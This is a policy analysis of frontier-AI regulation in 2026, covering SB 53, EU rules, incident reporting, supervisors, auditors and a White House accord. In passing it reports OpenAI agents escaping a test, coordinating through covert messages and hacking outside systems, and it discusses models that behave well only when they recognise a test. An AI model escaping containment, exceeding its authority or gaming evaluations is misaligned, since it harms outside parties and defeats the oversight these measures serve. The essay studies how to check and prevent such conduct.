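California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, sets thresholds and applies safeguards, and must update it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which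 is 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million for the same company.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Developers do not have to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to analyse four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories therefore cannot leave alignment out of their plans. However, they propose their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, and the AI Office has to judge whether those criteria are strict enough.

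The usual objection is that such plans become paperwork. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Binding developers to their own promises also rewards vague promises, because it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate isolation" for its hacking tests than a promise to cut every such test off from the internet.

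Oil companies have submitted careless plans and had them approved. When a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the company's approved spill plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the local wildlife and named an expert who had died years earlier. Officials had approved the walrus error in several rivals' plans too. Even a sound plan may fail if staff do not believe in it. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied an Australian mining company and found that at sites where workers distrusted management, people followed the company's safety system only superficially.

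Mandatory planning has nonetheless reduced at least one kind of harm. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required factories to plan how to cut their toxic chemicals, generally without requiring them to carry out the plans. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes at about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by nearly 30% more than the others, but the effect lasted only about six years.

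One plausible explanation is that planning led managers to find cheap improvements they had not looked for before, and that these eventually ran out. In AI they might run out more slowly, because each new model brings new faults to find. But factories reported their own releases, so changes in reporting could explain some of the drop. The states that passed these laws may also have differed from the rest in ways the comparison did not account for.

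A factory can estimate its releases in pounds every year, and an AI developer could count unauthorised refunds or deleted files. Catastrophes are much harder to study. If safety plans cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.7%, they would be very valuable, but no researcher could detect the change within a lifetime. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, but we can learn little from one failure about how many others the plans prevented.

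### When general duties should become specific rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with general principles and moving towards rules, and they list seven assumptions behind this advice. The events of 2026 support some of these assumptions better than others.

| Assumption | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change fast | Supported: OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would organise themselves |
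| Many safety practices are immature | Mostly supported, but isolating a dangerous test is ordinary computer security |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly supported, though UK AISI found vulnerabilities that developers then listed in their own model cards |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Mixed: OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without a legal order, but outsiders bore the harm from its escaped agents |
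| Regulators lack expertise and information | Supported: the Commission learned of some incidents from the press |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Strained: US officials restricted Fable without making much use of their own testers' results |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Strained: Anthropic shut Fable off for every customer because it could not check nationalities |

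The most important assumption is that regulators can judge safety practices. Schuett and colleagues think that assessing these practices is significantly easier than specifying them, and that regulators can ask outside experts for help. CAISI's staff may well have judged the model correctly before officials ignored them, so the Fable case does not refute this. The limits of alignment tests are a more serious problem. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the developer and the regulator may both misread the results, and the regulator may approve the developer's practices because of them.

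Schuett and colleagues point out that frontier developers are rich enough to bear this uncertainty. Anthropic did survive the suspension, but the uncertainty also harmed programmers and security teams, who lost a product they relied on and had no way to prepare for a rule that did not exist the day before.

Schuett and colleagues would favour detailed rules if adequate safety measures existed, if people outside the companies could improve them equally well, and if legal certainty were a priority. They think a few requirements are ready to be written in detail now, such as what developers must report about a model, while rules on preventing misuse or auditing training data should stay general. After the attacks of 2026, a requirement to isolate hacking tests also looks ready for detailed rules. A rule could require a second person to approve any connection from such a test to the internet,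 and require a log of all traffic. An inspector could check both without knowing whether the model is aligned.

Regulators sometimes move from rules to principles. Schuett and colleagues note that US nuclear regulation largely did this, starting with concrete rules that officials later modified. A government could therefore adopt a specific rule on isolation now and replace it with a broader duty if developers find better ways to contain their models.

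### Incident reports, whistleblowers and supervised trials

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies. The state trusts developers to design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and gives government bodies powers to check. These disclosure duties mainly reduce information asymmetry. They can also keep a regulator's knowledge current if the reports arrive quickly and officials read them.

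Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone could die or suffer serious injury. The state therefore has to know in advance which incidents are worth reporting. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to the attack by OpenAI's agents, and that State Senator Scott Wiener called this a mistake.

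The gap comes from the law's definitions, which Luskin (2025) sets out in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An agent that escaped and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone could fall outside both definitions. A regulator can learn a great deal from such an escape about the next one, much as aviation regulators learn from near misses.

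Even a better definition would have allowed a late report. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a report within 15 days would have been due by 4 August, 19 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked for proposals to widen the definition to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. A wider definition would require more staff. If it brought in 1,000 reports a year and each took two days to examine, the state would need about nine people working full time, a quarter as many as work in the EU's AI safety unit. Singer and colleagues therefore count how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

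An incident report is also of limited use if the evidence is gone. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. METR could count the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged only because records of them survived. Preserving logs is cheap, and a regulator could require it without knowing what the logs will contain.

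Nobody knows yet whether California's reports have made AI safer. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, the state's annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports start only in 2027, with identifying details removed. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that the original reports are exempt from public-records laws. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to be frank, but it could also stop a warning from reaching a rival in time, as happened with the two airlines that flew towards the same mountain in 1974.

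The same guide describes a duty that fits the summer's events better. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. An official could use the summaries to ask how a company contains its tests before anything escapes. But a summary covers only the risks that the developer thought to assess.

Sometimes employees know of a danger that their company won't admit. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, explain that the law protects any employee who reports that a developer is breaking it or making false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the company has broken no rule, the law protects only staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic risk. Legislators also removed the protection for outside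 evaluators at the last minute, so a non-disclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from warning a regulator. The omission is strange in a law that relies on verification, and legislators could correct it without more technical knowledge.

Regulators can also learn by watching a limited release. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries its product on a restricted group of real customers while officials observe and may relax some rules. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide them. If officials saw logs of 100,000 independent tasks without a serious failure, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of serious failures in that group was below about 1 in 33,000. The tasks would also look less like a test to the model, because they are customers' real work. But officials would learn little about rarer failures, or about customers who use the model differently.

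The evidence for sandboxes comes mostly from finance, and it does not measure whether officials go on to write better rules. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the British financial regulator's sandbox, so investors evidently valued the regulator's attention.

### Supervisors inside the company

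A regulator that finds reports too slow or not detailed enough can put its own staff inside the company. In the United States, teams of examiners work year-round on the largest banks. They read internal documents, question staff and tell the bank privately what to fix. They can press for changes before the bank breaks a specific rule. An examiner placed at an AI developer could read test logs, attend release meetings and notice when staff override a warning.

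This would reduce information asymmetry more than a written report could, because supervisors can ask about things that no form covers. They would also pick up some of the engineers' know-how, and they might notice company records that nobody has read, such as messages between agents that are supposed to be isolated from each other.

Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use supervision sparingly, because it gives officials wide discretion and sometimes little accountability. He would allow it only if it can achieve a goal that no other kind of regulation can, and if that goal matters more than the danger of giving officials such discretion. He concludes that supervising frontier AI developers meets these conditions.

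Wills's claim that other approaches cannot do the job is plausible, since compute thresholds become outdated quickly and models can recognise tests. It is less clear that supervision can do it. Bank examiners know roughly what a healthy bank looks like, but there is no agreement on what a well-aligned model looks like. An AI supervisor could still judge more ordinary things, such as whether a test environment has an open internet connection or whether the company investigates strange results. These mattered in the incidents of 2026, so supervision could be worthwhile even if supervisors never establish whether a model is aligned.

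Research on banks suggests that closer supervision can reduce risk at little visible cost. The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank may receive more attention than an equally large one in a district with bigger banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used this difference and found that the more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

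Supervisors can also know about a danger and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to correct them quickly enough.

Supervisors who share an office with the people they oversee are especially prone to capture. The Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf had even closer ties to the company. Moving supervisors between developers every year or two would weaken such ties and let them compare practices, though companies would worry about their secrets leaking. Governments also lack the staff. Placing four supervisors at each of six developers would take 24 people, or two-thirds of the EU's safety unit.

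Developers have offered something similar without a law requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators may see nearly as much as a government supervisor, but unless a contract or law prevents it, a company could limit what they see, forbid them to talk about it or ask them to leave. The companies that volunteer may also be the ones that least need outside scrutiny.

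A statute could turn evaluators who work at a developer's invitation into inspectors. Newsom's September order asked for recommendations on requiring developers to host a designated verification organisation on site to carry out regular audits. Schuett and colleagues suggested in 2024 that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Who employs the evaluators probably matters less than what the law lets them report and to whom.

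### Private verifiers

Governments that cannot hire enough specialists could let private firms do so. Hadfield and Clark propose a system of regulatory markets:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. It could be a number, such as how many fraudulent transactions a bank's AI system approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents from self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods achieve that outcome.
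3. The law requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulators set detailed requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. They compete with each other to find better methods.
5. The government oversees the private regulators, so that competition doesn't come at the expense of integrity.

Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce tools that a government would probably never build. For example, a private regulator might automatically sample a bank's transactions and check them with machine learning. A similar tool could search an AI agent's logs for actions that exceeded its authority. Private firms could also pay salaries closer to those at AI laboratories and replace an outdated method without waiting for a legislature. When they wrote, Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI.

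The government no longer has to know how to achieve the outcome, but it has to know whether a verifier has achieved it. This is feasible for fraud, which banks can count, and much harder for rare disasters. Suppose a careful verifier's clients average one serious incident per 20 model-years (one model in use for one year), and a lax verifier's clients average one per 10. After each verifier has overseen 20 model-years, there is a 26% chance that the careful one's clients have had two or more incidents and a 41% chance that the lax one's have had no more than one, so the government could easily renew the wrong verifier's licence.

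Verifiers could also compete by being lenient, as the credit-rating agencies had reason to do before 2008. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have private auditors measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the state's regulator and covering 473 factories, that showed how lenient such auditors can be and how to reduce that leniency. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did.

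For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment is strong evidence that a verifier's honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks it. A second team could likewise re-examine a random sample of an AI auditor's logs and test runs, although alignment is harder to re-measure than smoke.

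California's new audit laws address some of these conflicts. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, starting in 2029. Auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, evaluate their own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the audited matter at the developer in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years. These rules exclude an auditor who owns shares in a client, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

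The companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The criteria they must meet are due by 1 May 2027, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Neither law forces a developer to hire an auditor. The main incentive is that an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues. This avoids the complete shield from lawsuits that Depp feared, but the incentive may be too weak to attract a developer that expects a bad result.

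Illinois's S.B. 315 will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts the measure as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. An outside audit answers part of ARI's objection to SB 53, because someone other than the developer has to check whether the developer follows its plan. But a developer with a bad plan can still pass such an audit by following it fully.

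A single national body, rather than competing auditors, could test models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

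With one body, a developer could not shop for a lenient auditor, but industry funding could still influence the body. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry representatives on its board, although critics worry that public members can develop conflicts of interest too. The council's experts suggest that neutral funds pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because a developer would gain the most from a small concession in the definition of safety.

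The experts also warn that the body would have early access to every frontier model, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Foreign governments may not accept its verdicts, and it would need specialists whom the companies already employ. There is also no settled science of measurement for it to apply. Testing every model in the same way would make results comparable, but any mistake in the test would be repeated across the whole industry, whereas rival verifiers might make different mistakes.

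### What the outside auditors would check

The White House chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord that, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

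1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This is close to an alignment standard, and it addresses what went wrong in July. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a test method, and the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards themselves. If a company chooses both its auditor and the meaning of "unintended", the auditor can confirm only that the controls do what the company meant them to do.

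In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londono welcomes the companies' joint commitment with the White House as a path to self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Self-regulation uses the developers' knowledge, and companies can change their standards quickly, but it lets them choose the outcomes that Hadfield and Clark want a government to set.

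California may soon try that. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations from a process that Hadfield advised. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order developers to shut down a model immediately. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

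According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, none of this was law in early December, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to follow through. If legislators agree, the state will face the knowledge problem again when it writes the baseline. Some parts of the baseline require little knowledge of alignment. Inspectors can check that a developer isolates its tests, keeps its logs and can shut its model down, and a verifier could test the shutdown procedure regularly, like a fire drill.

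The cap on self-improvement would be harder to calibrate. Wiblin describes it as a limit on the computing power a company may use to have AIs do AI research. A hard limit suits a danger that could become very large if developers go too far, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. But officials would have to set the limit with little evidence. They would also have to distinguish research by an AI from research by an engineer who uses an AI coding assistant all day.

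The state would also have to specify how often a model may fail. Moses observes that no current law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A verifier might report that an agent exceeded its authority in three of 10,000 sampled tasks, and a supervisor might confirm that the sample was fair. Neither has the authority to make the value judgement that three is acceptable. US nuclear regulators made a similar judgement in the risk goals they published in 1986.
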